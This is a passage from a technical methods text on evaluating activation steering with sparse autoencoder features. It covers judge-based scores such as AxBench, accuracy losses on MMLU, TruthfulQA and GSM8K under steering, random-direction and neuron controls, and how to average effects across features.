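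A low score for an SAE feature could mean that its direction has little effect, or that its label is wrong. Supervised directions can't score low for the second reason, because they are trained on examples of the label. Wu and colleagues accept that shallow labels explain at least part of the SAE result. This sensitivity to labels is useful for testing an interpretation, but it prevents AxBench from showing how strongly the directions act. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) also points out that AxBench assumes a fixed list of concepts, while methods that find features without labels each find different concepts.

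The overall score is also a better measure of control over the model than of whether a feature's label is correct. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a feature they had labelled "China" and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model's answer listed the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. It scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and therefore 0 overall, although it is about the strongest possible evidence for the label. A test of a label should use the concept rating as the result and the other two ratings to check for damage.

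Those two ratings are also weaker checks than their names suggest, since a false answer can get full marks on both. The instruction prompt tells the judge to consider only whether the answer is on topic, and the fluency prompt tells it to ignore whether the text fits its wider context.

### How far the judge can be trusted

Judges make mistakes on individual answers. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a feature labelled "training" on a request for a picture of a house made of text characters, and the model built the house largely out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. With a feature labelled "spain", it wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. It may have been right that neither text was about training or Spain in the ordinary sense, but a researcher who read only the scores would have missed two effects that clearly fit the labels. One strongly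 steered sample in *AxBench* describes sunshine, picnics and laughter and never discusses natural selection, the subject of the instruction, yet the printed ratings are 0 for the concept of enjoyable experiences and 2 for the instruction. The sample before it has the same ratings, so this could be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

Comparisons between methods seem more reliable. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), 23 people rated 296 outputs, and their ratings put the methods in the same order as the judge's. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, students tended to give some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods. Random errors in single ratings largely cancel in an average over hundreds of features, but not over one feature and a handful of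 prompts, so an experimenter working at that scale should read the outputs.

Some labels are also hard to score fairly. If a feature represents repeated punctuation, text that fits the label will score poorly on fluency.

### Scores since AxBench

Later studies have raised the scores of SAE features considerably, but prompting still does better. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. They credit the selection with a two- to threefold improvement. However, their run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so at layer 31 three-quarters of the gain over *AxBench* came from something else. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. With 500 features per layer, chance differences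 in the instructions are unlikely to produce a gap that large, so a difference in the judge or the set-up is more plausible.

The selected features also cover only a subset of the concepts, while the published scores for prompting and supervised directions cover all 500. If the subset contains easier concepts, those methods would score higher on it too. Jørgensen and Hansen saw something similar. Their relabelled features scored close to LoRA, but prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler. Simpler labels don't fully explain the features' gain, because on the concept rating alone the relabelled features nearly caught up with prompting, which had been well ahead with the old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned each feature separately, which they count as another difference from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues chose a factor for each concept too,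 using fewer prompts.

Xenos and colleagues later found that unsteered models scored between 0.15 and 0.17 on AxBench's scale, presumably because ordinary answers sometimes contain the concept by chance. SAE features averaged 0.165 in *AxBench*, so steering with them may have worked no better, on average, than not steering. The two studies used different judges and concepts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and *AxBench* gives no unsteered score. Xenos and colleagues also propose a new steering method that learns from labelled examples. It scored 0.78 on a Llama model and 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 0.97 and 1.03.

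Newer papers often report the effect of steering separately from the damage it does to the output. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the concept rating to measure the effect and combines the other two ratings to measure the damage. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) plots its target score against steering strength and connects the points only where the text scores above a cutoff for fluency and format. For testing labels, either approach is better than a single combined number, because readers can tell whether a feature had no effect or had an effect but also damaged the output.

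### Accuracy on benchmarks

Accuracy on a standard test is the least direct of these measures, and steering easily lowers it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They clamped a feature that makes the model refuse requests, then ran three tests unrelated to refusal: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

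| Intervention | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| SAE reconstruction, no steering | 66.5 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Refusal feature at 10 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Refusal feature at 12 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Second refusal feature at 12 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Both features | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

The second row shows that running the model through the SAE does little harm, so most of the loss must come from the amplified feature. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals to answer the test questions and found none, so refusals don't explain the loss. A system prompt that told the model to avoid harmful content left MMLU at 68.0 per cent and GSM8K at 83.5 per cent, so caution alone doesn't make the model worse at mathematics.

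O'Brien and colleagues then amplified a feature for Western philosophy. The model brought up philosophy where it was irrelevant, and accuracy sometimes fell even further than with the refusal feature. The researchers conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering rather than a trade-off between safety and ability. The evidence for this is good but narrow, because both features came from the same short list of features active while the model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, and a philosophy feature is not a neutral comparison.

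The table also shows that the damage depends on the direction of the push as well as its length. This SAE's decoder vectors have equal length, so clamping either of the two refusal features to 12 moves the stream the same distance wherever both are inactive. Clamping the first lowered GSM8K accuracy by 47 points, while clamping the second lowered it by only 6. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself mean that the push was too long, and a feature may still be relevant to the task even if the drop is small.

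### Separating a specific effect from general damage

A test of a feature's label needs at least two kinds of task, run at the same steering strength: one whose score should change if the label is right, and one whose score should not. Steering the first refusal feature lowered the GSM8K score from 82.5 to 35.6 per cent. Someone who had labelled that feature "mathematical reasoning" and run only GSM8K could have taken the fall as strong support, but the MMLU results would have shown the mistake. Similarly, steering Anthropic's gender bias feature also changed the score for age bias, which a test of gender bias alone would have missed.

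Raw differences between tasks can mislead because each task has its own floor. A model that guesses gets 25 per cent on MMLU, which has four options per question, and about 50 on TruthfulQA in the true-or-false form that O'Brien and colleagues used. Guessing gets almost nothing on GSM8K. A fairer figure is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

$$\frac{\text{steered accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{unsteered accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

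With the first refusal feature at 12, the model's raw scores fell by 33 points on MMLU, 11 on TruthfulQA and 47 on GSM8K. By the corrected measure, the model kept about 25 per cent of its ability on both MMLU and TruthfulQA, and 43 per cent on GSM8K. TruthfulQA therefore had the smallest raw loss, but its corrected loss was about the same as MMLU's and larger than GSM8K's.

The tasks should also have answers of similar length. If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of sending an answer astray, an answer of one letter almost always survives, while a 200-token solution survives only 37 per cent of the time. General damage can then look like a specific loss of reasoning. Something of this kind may have happened when O'Brien and colleagues steered a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B:

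| Clamped value | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| 2.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |

At a steering value of 2.5, the model kept 77 to 79 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on each test. At 3, it kept 65 per cent on MMLU and 55 per cent on TruthfulQA but only 9 per cent on GSM8K. An experimenter who tried only the higher value could have wrongly reported a mathematics feature, citing the smaller losses on MMLU and TruthfulQA as evidence. A better off-target task to compare with GSM8K would also require several sentences of correct work, such as following a long set of instructions.

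Accuracy can also fall because the scoring program can't find an answer. Overall accuracy is the share of outputs with a readable answer (the parse rate) multiplied by the accuracy among those outputs. A score of 36 per cent could come from a model that has lost the ability to find the answer, and so always gives a readable answer but is right only 36 per cent of the time. It could equally come from a model that has lost the format, and gives a readable answer to only 52 per cent of questions but gets 69 per cent of those right, which is as good as unsteered Phi-3 Mini. Experimenters should report both the parse rate and the accuracy of readable answers, although the latter may overstate the model's ability if it still gives readable answers mainly to easier questions. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a second Llama feature to 6, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.00 per cent, so the model had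 probably stopped answering "True" or "False" at all.

A readable answer may still have little to do with the question. On MMLU, steered Phi-3 Mini chose "C" far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly. It scored about 36 per cent, the same as if it had chosen "C" regardless of the question three-quarters of the time and answered the rest normally. A table of how often the model picks each letter shows this bias, and repeating the test with the options in a different order shows how much the bias lowers accuracy.

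For free text, the usual check on damage is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the tokens are, on average, under a reference model. It detects scrambled text but can miss loops, since "hair" is very predictable after ten repetitions of "hair". Choosing a strength for many mentions and low perplexity could therefore select one at which the model only repeats itself. Arad and colleagues chose strengths by the ratio of these two measures, but guarded against loops by discarding any strength that produced more than three listed tokens per text. A program that searches for repeated phrases detects loops more directly, though it can miss a collapse in vocabulary (see "Baselines and controls").

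None of these checks would catch fluent nonsense. With the philosophy feature amplified, Phi-3 Mini wrote that the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles were the work of "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Mixing a few easy questions with known answers into the steered prompts can reveal such errors and show how inconsistently they occur. Under the same steering, the model correctly placed the United Nations headquarters in New York and didn't mention philosophy.

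## Baselines and controls

A steered model's score means little without a comparison, and each comparison can rule out a different alternative explanation of the result.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it can remove |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model | The model would have written this anyway |
| The model with the SAE inserted but no feature changed | The SAE's reconstruction error changed the output |
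| Random directions with the same displacement length | Any push of this size would have done it |
| Another feature of similar strength and frequency | Any direction that the model uses would have done it |
| A direction learned from labelled examples | Simpler methods would have found the same thing |
| An instruction in the prompt | Any mention of the concept would have done it |
| A case with a known answer | The experiment could not have detected the effect |

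### The unsteered model and the unedited SAE

The unsteered model should get the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring as the steered one. Its score is often well above zero. For example, some unsteered models did about as well on AxBench's scale as SAE features had. The score can also be so high that amplification has little room to raise it. Gemma-2-2B gave a disclaimer about being an AI in 97.2 per cent of its answers to three introspective questions, and amplifying a feature labelled as a disclaimer did not change that figure until the text began to break down.

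If the code replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the baseline should be the model running with the unedited reconstruction. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured the effects of features in GPT-2 small against this baseline. In Phi-3 Mini, the SAE alone raised the school mathematics score by 3 points, so using the original model as the baseline would have included those points in the measured effect of steering.

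### Random directions of the same length

A matched random direction tests whether the size of a push explains its effect. The experimenter draws a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ of length one and gives it the same displacement length as the feature:

$$\mathbf{x}'_{rand} = \mathbf{x} + \lVert \mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x} \rVert\,\mathbf{r}.$$

In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between the random vector $\mathbf{r}$ and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so $\mathbf{r}$ has almost no component along the feature's direction.

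In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested directions that switch the language a model writes in, using a push of equal length in a random direction as the control. Srivastav recorded activations on pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages, found the main directions along which the activations varied, and kept the one that best separated the languages. In a Qwen model with about 2 billion parameters, steering from English towards Chinese made 99.4 per cent of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for the random push. Steering from Chinese towards English reduced the Chinese share from 89 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while the random push reduced it only to 86.6 per cent.

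The random-push control is more useful when the steering is towards English. A damaged model is unlikely to start writing Chinese by accident, but it could easily stop writing Chinese, for instance by repeating punctuation. The control makes it implausible that the model stopped because of damage.

A single random direction may be unusual, so it is better to draw many and treat their effects as a distribution. If the feature under test were just another random direction, it would beat all five of five random ones 17 per cent of the time, and all fifty of fifty 2 per cent of the time. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports each effect $e$ as a distance from the random average, in standard deviations:

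$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{null}}{\sigma_{null}}.$$

Suppose steering along random directions raises an answer's score by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A feature that raises the score by 0.3 then has a $z$ of 1, and about one random direction in six would raise it at least as much.

Xun applied this test to Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from different stages of training. At six model sizes and eight stages, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly. In 43 of the 48 combinations, steering along the probe's direction had an effect within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. It did significant harm in four, all early in training, and helped in one, with a $z$ of 2.49. If the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution, chance alone would give about one of 48 results a $z$ above 2 and one a $z$ below −2, so the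 one success is no evidence of control. Four harmful results are somewhat more than chance would produce.

A null result could also mean that the measurement was too noisy. Xun records the typical size of a random push's effect for each model, stage and task, and counts any smaller effect as unresolved. The effects also stayed flat as the push grew, which makes it less likely that the steering was too weak.

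### The steering-grid study

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Michael Riegler and Birk Torpmann-Hagen steered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with single features, sets of three features and random directions, over a range of coefficients. When asked what fascinates them, these models tend to use a narrow vocabulary. Qwen writes about consciousness and reality, for example, and Gemma about being an AI. The researchers looked for features that were much more active on such answers than on recipes and practical instructions, then steered with those features on three prompts of each kind.

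Subtracting each model's top feature reduced the share of introspective answers containing the typical words from 93 to 9 per cent in Qwen, from 100 to 17 per cent in Gemma and from 97 to 40 per cent in Llama. An experimenter who ran no further tests would have considered the labels confirmed.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next steered three Qwen features together, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. The squared length of a sum of three unit vectors is 3 plus twice the sum of their pairwise cosines. The cosines were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the summed vector had a length of 1.91. A coefficient of −500 on the set therefore moves the stream by about 955, close to the 1,000 that a coefficient of −1,000 gives for one feature or one random direction.

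| | Philosophy feature at −1,000 | Joint set at −500 | 50 random directions at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream length relative to unsteered | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Cosine with unsteered stream | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Completions with placeholder codes | 1 of 90 | 7 of 72 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Completions flagged by a loop detector | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary relative to unsteered | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

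The stream changed by nearly the same amount in all three conditions, but the text failed in different ways. Under joint suppression, some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes in place of content. One was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Random pushes mostly left a recognisable recipe. A program that searches for such codes flagged 9.7 per cent of the joint completions and 0.25 per cent of the random ones, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals are far apart. On the recipe prompt alone, it flagged 4 of 12 joint completions and 2 of 400 random ones. The researchers read every flagged text and found that three of the six random ones contained only ordinary brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". None of the seven joint ones was a false alarm of that kind.

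This is good evidence that the size of the push does not explain the codes, but the comparison favours the joint set in some respects. One pattern the program searches for, "Vc." followed by a number, was taken from a joint completion. All 72 joint completions came from one direction, so they are weak evidence about other sets of features. Random directions also set off the loop detector twice as often as the features did. In Qwen, feature and random directions differed more in the kind of damage they did than in the amount, whereas the paper's abstract describes only feature directions as damaging unrelated tasks.

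To check whether any three features would have produced the codes, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen built five other sets of three. These features were active on the practical prompts but not specific to either kind of prompt, and the sets had similar angles and total length. None of their 360 completions contained the codes, so the codes were specific to the original set. The original set was not unusually disruptive, since all five others triggered the loop detector more often, in 8 to 54 per cent of completions.

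The researchers conclude that the three features can substitute for one another, but that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with content. (The section "What steering and ablation each show" covers such redundancy.) The experiment does not establish this, because subtracting a fixed vector is not the same as removing a feature. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on practical ones. Unless its decoder vector is very long, a push of −500 drives the activation far below zero. On a recipe, the feature had hardly any activation to remove.

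Differences in push length also account for most of the gap in effect between the joint set and a single feature. At +500, the joint set put philosophical words into 32 of 36 practical answers, while the philosophy feature put them into none of 45. At +1,000, the philosophy feature displaces the stream about as far as the joint set does at +500, and it put philosophical words into 25 of 45 answers.

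The results for the other models are similar. In Llama, subtracting a joint set of features at a coefficient of 10 broke 21 per cent of the practical answers, and subtracting one feature at 10 broke none. At 17.9, which matches the length of the joint set's displacement, the single feature broke 12.5 per cent and reduced the vocabulary as severely as the joint set did. In Gemma, a joint set at +200 broke 58 per cent, and random directions of the same length broke 1.7 per cent. The single feature broke none at +200 but 39 per cent at +400, a slightly larger displacement than the joint set's 345. So in these two models there is strong evidence that features do more damage than random directions, but much weaker evidence that combining features has a special effect.

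### A disclaimer feature that changes voice

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also varied the coefficient of the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on eight questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is sentient. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the answers contained a disclaimer. The share fell to 3 per cent at −1,000, as expected from the label, but it also fell to 34 per cent at +500 and to zero at +1,000. At +500, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

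The result may be surprising partly because the feature was poorly labeled. The researchers showed two separate runs of Claude four unsteered texts that strongly activated the feature. Both runs described introspective reflection, and neither proposed "AI self-disclaimer". If the feature represents introspective reflection, amplifying it should produce a contemplative voice. Steering also degraded the text. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

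Gemma provides a cleaner example. Subtracting its disclaimer feature at −200 raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 6 to 100 per cent, while vocabulary stayed as varied as normal. The feature's label gave no reason to expect this change. Since 61 per cent of the answers still contained a disclaimer, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen are not quite right to describe the "we" voice as replacing it.

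Such curves need a check on text quality, as other features show. One Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", seemed to follow the same pattern. Philosophical words appeared in about half of the outputs up to +500 and in only 1 per cent at +1,000. But at +1,000, 89 per cent of the outputs were loops or jumbled words, so the fall came from the text breaking down, not from a change of voice. The researchers screened their top fifty Qwen features for changes of voice. Their rule flagged one candidate, which turned out to be repetitive junk. Qwen's text was already badly repetitive at the strengths that altered its style, so this result does not show that changes of voice are rare.

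### Damage that loop detectors miss

The loop detector in this study flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or repeats a character 21 times in a row. With the joint Qwen set at +500, it flagged none of the practical answers. But their vocabulary was only 35% as varied as normal, and every answer lacked variety or repeated a five-word sequence. The model was repeating whole phrases, which none of the three rules covers.

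Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by its total number of words, then comparing the result with that for unsteered answers to the same prompts. This measure can miss loops, so experimenters need both it and a loop detector. Steering with one of the unrelated sets of three features set off the loop detector in 54 per cent of completions, but produced a more varied vocabulary than normal.

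A limit on perplexity would have made matters worse here, by rejecting the contemplative answers, which showed the change of voice, and accepting the repetitive junk from the screen. The junk was mostly single words separated by commas, and its average negative log-probability per token under the unsteered model was only 1.3 times that of normal text. For the contemplative answers, the ratio was 6.8.

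### Why a random direction is not a neutral control

Steering Qwen along random directions reduced the variety of its vocabulary by a third and made 8.5 per cent of its completions degenerate, so a random direction is not a placebo. Random steering also changed what the model wrote about. When asked what fascinates it, the model sometimes chose "substitution puzzles and cross puzzles". Almost any steering vector of this length could therefore reduce talk of consciousness.

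Subtracting the result of random steering from the feature's result can hide how much steering damages the model. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on a test without steering, 60 per cent when steered in random directions and 55 per cent when steered with a feature. The 5-point difference is a fair estimate of the feature's specific effect, but the model steered with the feature has lost 25 points. Experimenters should report all three scores, along with the spread of scores across random directions.

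Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. In Llama, steering with random vectors left the vocabulary about 90 per cent as varied as normal, while steering with the top feature at the same vector length cut it to 27 per cent. Later layers clearly responded much more to the feature. They might respond just as much to hundreds of other features, so a stronger effect than random directions does not confirm the feature's label.

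A stricter control uses random vectors drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that they lie mostly along directions in which natural activations vary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used such vectors to initialize SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and the same method would work for steering. Using other features as controls is stricter still.

### Other features and single neurons

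A control feature should have a similar maximum activation to the feature under test, so that the same amplification level shifts the model's activations by a similar distance. It should also be active about as often, because a feature active on half of all tokens may affect almost any text, while a rare one may not. The control's label should predict a different effect.

A harder test uses features with nearly the same label. In an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promoted, but closer inspection revealed differences between them, and one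 was not specific to blue. The exercise shows that a label can fit several features equally well when only one of them affects the answer to a prompt, but it does not show how often this happens, because the researchers selected groups with a single effective feature.

With enough control directions, an experimenter can estimate how often a striking result occurs by chance. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* does this for claims of identity by pushing the residual stream along each of the model's 442,368 MLP neuron vectors, in both directions, and asking "Who are you?" Each neuron's vector is fixed, and the neuron adds it to the stream multiplied by its activation. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9 per cent), the model claimed to be something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

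The count has limitations. The added vectors were up to 1.25 times as long as the residual stream vector, a language model classified the replies, and the experiment used only one question. The replies were also somewhat unstable, as only 536 of 580 clear personas reproduced when the prompts were batched differently. Even so, the count is a reason for caution about the assistant feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Suppressing that feature made Claude 3 Sonnet call itself a person, but thousands of unselected neurons in a different model have comparable effects. The Golden Gate Bridge result is much safer because the researchers had linked the feature to the bridge before they steered with it. If the chance of producing some false identity is one in 26, the chance of producing that particular identity is far smaller.

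Neurons are also a serious alternative to SAE features as tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training or labelled examples. They found that the output vectors of single neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

This is surprising given the neuron described earlier that responded to both academic citations and Korean text. Part of the explanation is that a neuron can activate on unrelated texts and still contribute only one concept at a time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, based on when it activates, does not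 mention the name. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

Arora, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that an SAE was needed to find the direction, though these findings don't count against the label of an SAE feature that steers as expected.

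A comparison between features and neurons is fair only if the experimenter searches both in the same way. An experimenter who reports the best of 1,000 features should also report the best of 1,000 neurons.

### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also replace the whole SAE with one that has learned less. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. In one version they froze the decoder directions, and in another they froze the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder directions move only as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

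These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well automated labels fit, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge. So good scores on these tests do not show that training found the model's own features.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of length 0.6, which is large in a space where unrelated directions have cosines of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is more interesting for steering because its encoder still learns when each feature should be active, so a feature can get a sensible label while its decoder direction is random. Amplifying that feature alone should not produce the labeled effect, and if it passed a steering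 test anyway, the test would be a poor one. The editing score can't show whether single features fail in this way, because an edit that changes many features at once might combine random directions into a useful one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. If real SAEs behave similarly, a feature labelled as a rare concept may have a decoder direction that matches no true feature, even when the SAE reconstructs its input well.

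Another control is to randomise the language model's weights and train the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on random models could get label scores surprisingly close to those from trained models. One explanation it considers is that the SAEs pick up structure that is already in the text and that a random network preserves. This control is useful for testing labels but not steering, because a random model doesn't produce coherent text for steering to change.

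### Supervised directions and prompts

A direction learned from labelled examples shows how much of the effect can be achieved without an SAE. In *AxBench*, supervised directions mostly steered better than SAE features, and prompting did better still. These comparisons should match the added vectors by length, since methods scale their vectors differently. Srivastav did this when comparing the language directions with a supervised method, measuring length relative to the residual stream.

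The result of a comparison can depend on how much effort went into the baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAE features at first seemed to help with probing in difficult settings, such as those with little data, but improved baselines then matched their results. The paper also discusses earlier studies with mixed results. In one, ablating SAE features beat the baselines when labelled examples were scarce, and in another, clamping features was worse than existing methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. The amount of training data also matters, because comparing a method with a supervised baseline trained on thousands of examples is a different test from comparing it with one trained on ten.

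A prompt is a useful control because it introduces the concept without pushing the activations off-distribution. It can show whether a side effect comes from the concept itself, as prompts about abortion suggested for Anthropic's pro-life feature. If only steering produces the side effect, the direction or strength of the steering is a more likely cause. A short prompt can also show that a feature does very little. For example, supplying the word "Since" gave almost the same benefit as steering with Xie's mathematics feature.

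Srivastav studied how much switching languages lowers a model's score on 200 science questions, comparing a prompt to answer in Chinese with moderate and strong steering. This comparison separates the drop caused by steering from the drop caused by answering in Chinese. Comparing the steered scores only with the unsteered English score would not separate the two.

### Tests with a known answer

A positive control is a case where the experimenter already knows what the result should be. Without one, a null result could mean that the feature has no effect, that the code is faulty or that the measure is insensitive. A simple positive control for steering is to use a direction with a well-established effect, such as Srivastav's language axis, and confirm that the same code and scoring reproduce that effect.

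Xie and Al-Moubayed built a positive control for attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. One of these methods was SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs according to what each adds in combination with the others. The researchers made pairs of sentences in which they knew what caused the change in sentiment. They made some pairs by deleting the only emotional word from a sentence, and others by adding an emotional clause to a neutral one.

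Before scoring the methods, they checked their measure, the difference between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. It moved in the right direction for 77 per cent of deletions and 70 per cent of insertions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. So the measure was wrong in about a quarter of cases with an obvious answer. This noise may explain some of the poor agreement they found between attributions and interventions on ordinary sentences.

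They then tested whether attribution could pick out the features whose activations the edit had changed. It ranked a changed feature above an unaffected one 79 per cent of the time for insertions but 52 per cent for deletions, barely better than chance. This is probably because deleting a word switches its features off, leaving little in the edited sentence for attribution to detect. A positive control that only added emotional words would have made the method look reliable in general.

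The design of a positive control can also guarantee its result. SHAP compares each input with a reference value, and Xie and Al-Moubayed used a fixed reference from the training data. If they had used the original sentence's activations instead, the scores would have been proportional to the change in activation, and the control would have succeeded automatically. They chose the unaffected features at random. Choosing them from the features with the highest average SHAP scores would have biased the control towards failure.

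## Choosing features and averaging over them

Many claims are about a group of features, for example that "reasoning features" improve accuracy in mathematics. Experimenters usually test such a claim by steering each feature in a set and averaging the results. The average depends on how they chose the set, and two sets can have the same average even if their features behave very differently.

### What an average estimates

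Suppose an experimenter steers 20 features one at a time. Two of them raise accuracy on a test by 10 points and the other 18 do nothing, so the mean effect is 1 point. A reader who sees only the mean could wrongly conclude that each feature helps slightly. In another set of 20, ten features raise accuracy by 10 points and ten lower it by 10. The mean is 0, the same as if steering did nothing, although every feature has a large effect.

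| Effects of the 20 features, in points | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at +10, eighteen at 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ten at +10, ten at −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Twenty at +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mean effect across a set of features estimates the effect of one drawn at random from it. This helps someone who plans to steer with whatever features a selection rule picks. It is little help in judging whether any feature controls the behaviour, since one well-tested feature would be enough to show that. With only three features, as in the averages discussed under "A test case: supposed reasoning features on mathematics and science benchmarks", a single feature can account for the whole mean.

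Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes stating every result of this kind as an average over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. Asiaee's tests on a small network that recognises handwritten digits show why the second distribution matters. Asiaee swapped internal values between pairs of images, in the network and in a compressed version of it, and checked whether the two gave the same answer. One compressed version agreed with the original 98.4 per cent of the time when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. In a steering experiment, the distribution of interventions includes both the rule for choosing features and the strengths applied to them.

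Khan and colleagues measured how much the steering strength needed varies between features. They steered 100 features related to refusal at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded the lowest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 points. This coefficient was 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one. The other 12 did not reach this threshold even at 20. Averaging at a coefficient of 2 would therefore mix features that reach the threshold with many that need a higher coefficient.

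Leaving out the failures can also distort an average. In Gemma-2-9B, 2 of 75 features failed to reach the threshold at layer 20, compared with 46 of 100 at layer 36. The mean coefficients, 4.25 at layer 20 and 4.83 at layer 36, don't reflect this difference because they include only the features that reached the threshold. All of these features had passed an earlier check that their directions changed the model's output, so the success rates don't apply to refusal-related features in general.

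A single feature's effect is itself an average over prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier findings that the same steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Steering a feature with a mean effect of zero may therefore improve some answers and worsen others.

### Questions and features as separate sources of variance

An experiment with 20 features and 200 questions produces 4,000 steered answers, but it doesn't provide 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. Let $d_{ij}$ be the change in the score on question $j$ when the experimenter steers feature $i$. A simple model splits it into four parts:

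$$d_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean effect, $a_i$ is how far feature $i$ differs from it, and $b_j$ is how far question $j$ does. Some questions have large values of $b_j$ because the model was close to changing its answer anyway, so almost any push tips it. The remainder, $e_{ij}$, is specific to one feature on one question. If these parts vary independently, with variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the average over $F$ features and $Q$ questions is

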